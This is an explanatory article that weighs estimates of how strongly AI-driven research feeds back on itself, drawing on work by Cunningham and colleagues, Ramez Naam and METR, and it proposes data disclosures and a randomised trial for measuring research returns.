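In September, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. In their formula, Naam's estimate would mean that the 16 index points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had raised research effort by only about 30% to 60%.

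Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's engineers had become twice as productive, and labour has a weight between one third and 0.6, research effort would have risen by 26% to 52%. Most of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from treating the fourfold survey answer as accurate.

Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's assessment has since weakened that argument. His other points, about diminishing returns and AI's limited ability to carry out long research tasks, don't depend on the recent trend.

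*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes four attempts at autonomous AI research and finds weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to establish how common these weaknesses are, but poor taste would hold research back even if AI did all the coding well.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test in which METR gave an agent the well-defined goal of making a small language model train faster. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People were still finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, but they suggest that buying more AI labour may soon stop helping unless the AI also becomes more capable.

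AI's research ability might improve suddenly, though. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a famous open problem. If AI's research ability improves in the same way, the average return since 2025 will be a poor guide to the return from the next few models.

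### The data that companies could publish

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that the companies could share without revealing their methods.

| Part of the calculation | What is uncertain | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter, r | How fast software and research effort have grown since 2024 | Training compute of recent models; research spending on staff, data, experiments and AI labour |
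| Research effort gained per index point | How much a better model adds to research | Trials with different models; the share of technical advances that AI produces |
| Index points gained per unit of efficiency | Whether new algorithms help small and large models equally | Efficiency measurements at several model sizes |

It would be especially useful to know what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers, but no company publishes this. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the return per index point equals that share multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that would be worth as much as one index point. Older estimates imply that this increase is 15% to 30%, so AI labour would have to account for between half and all of research spending to reach a return of 15%. This range is only a rough guide because the estimates come from two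 separate studies with different tasks.

A randomised trial would measure the return without those assumptions. A company could give a new model to some research teams while the others kept the old one, then compare how much each group improved the next training run. The teams could not share results during the trial, which could be expensive. Companies now release new models every few months, so they could repeat the trial to find out whether each index point adds more to research than the last.
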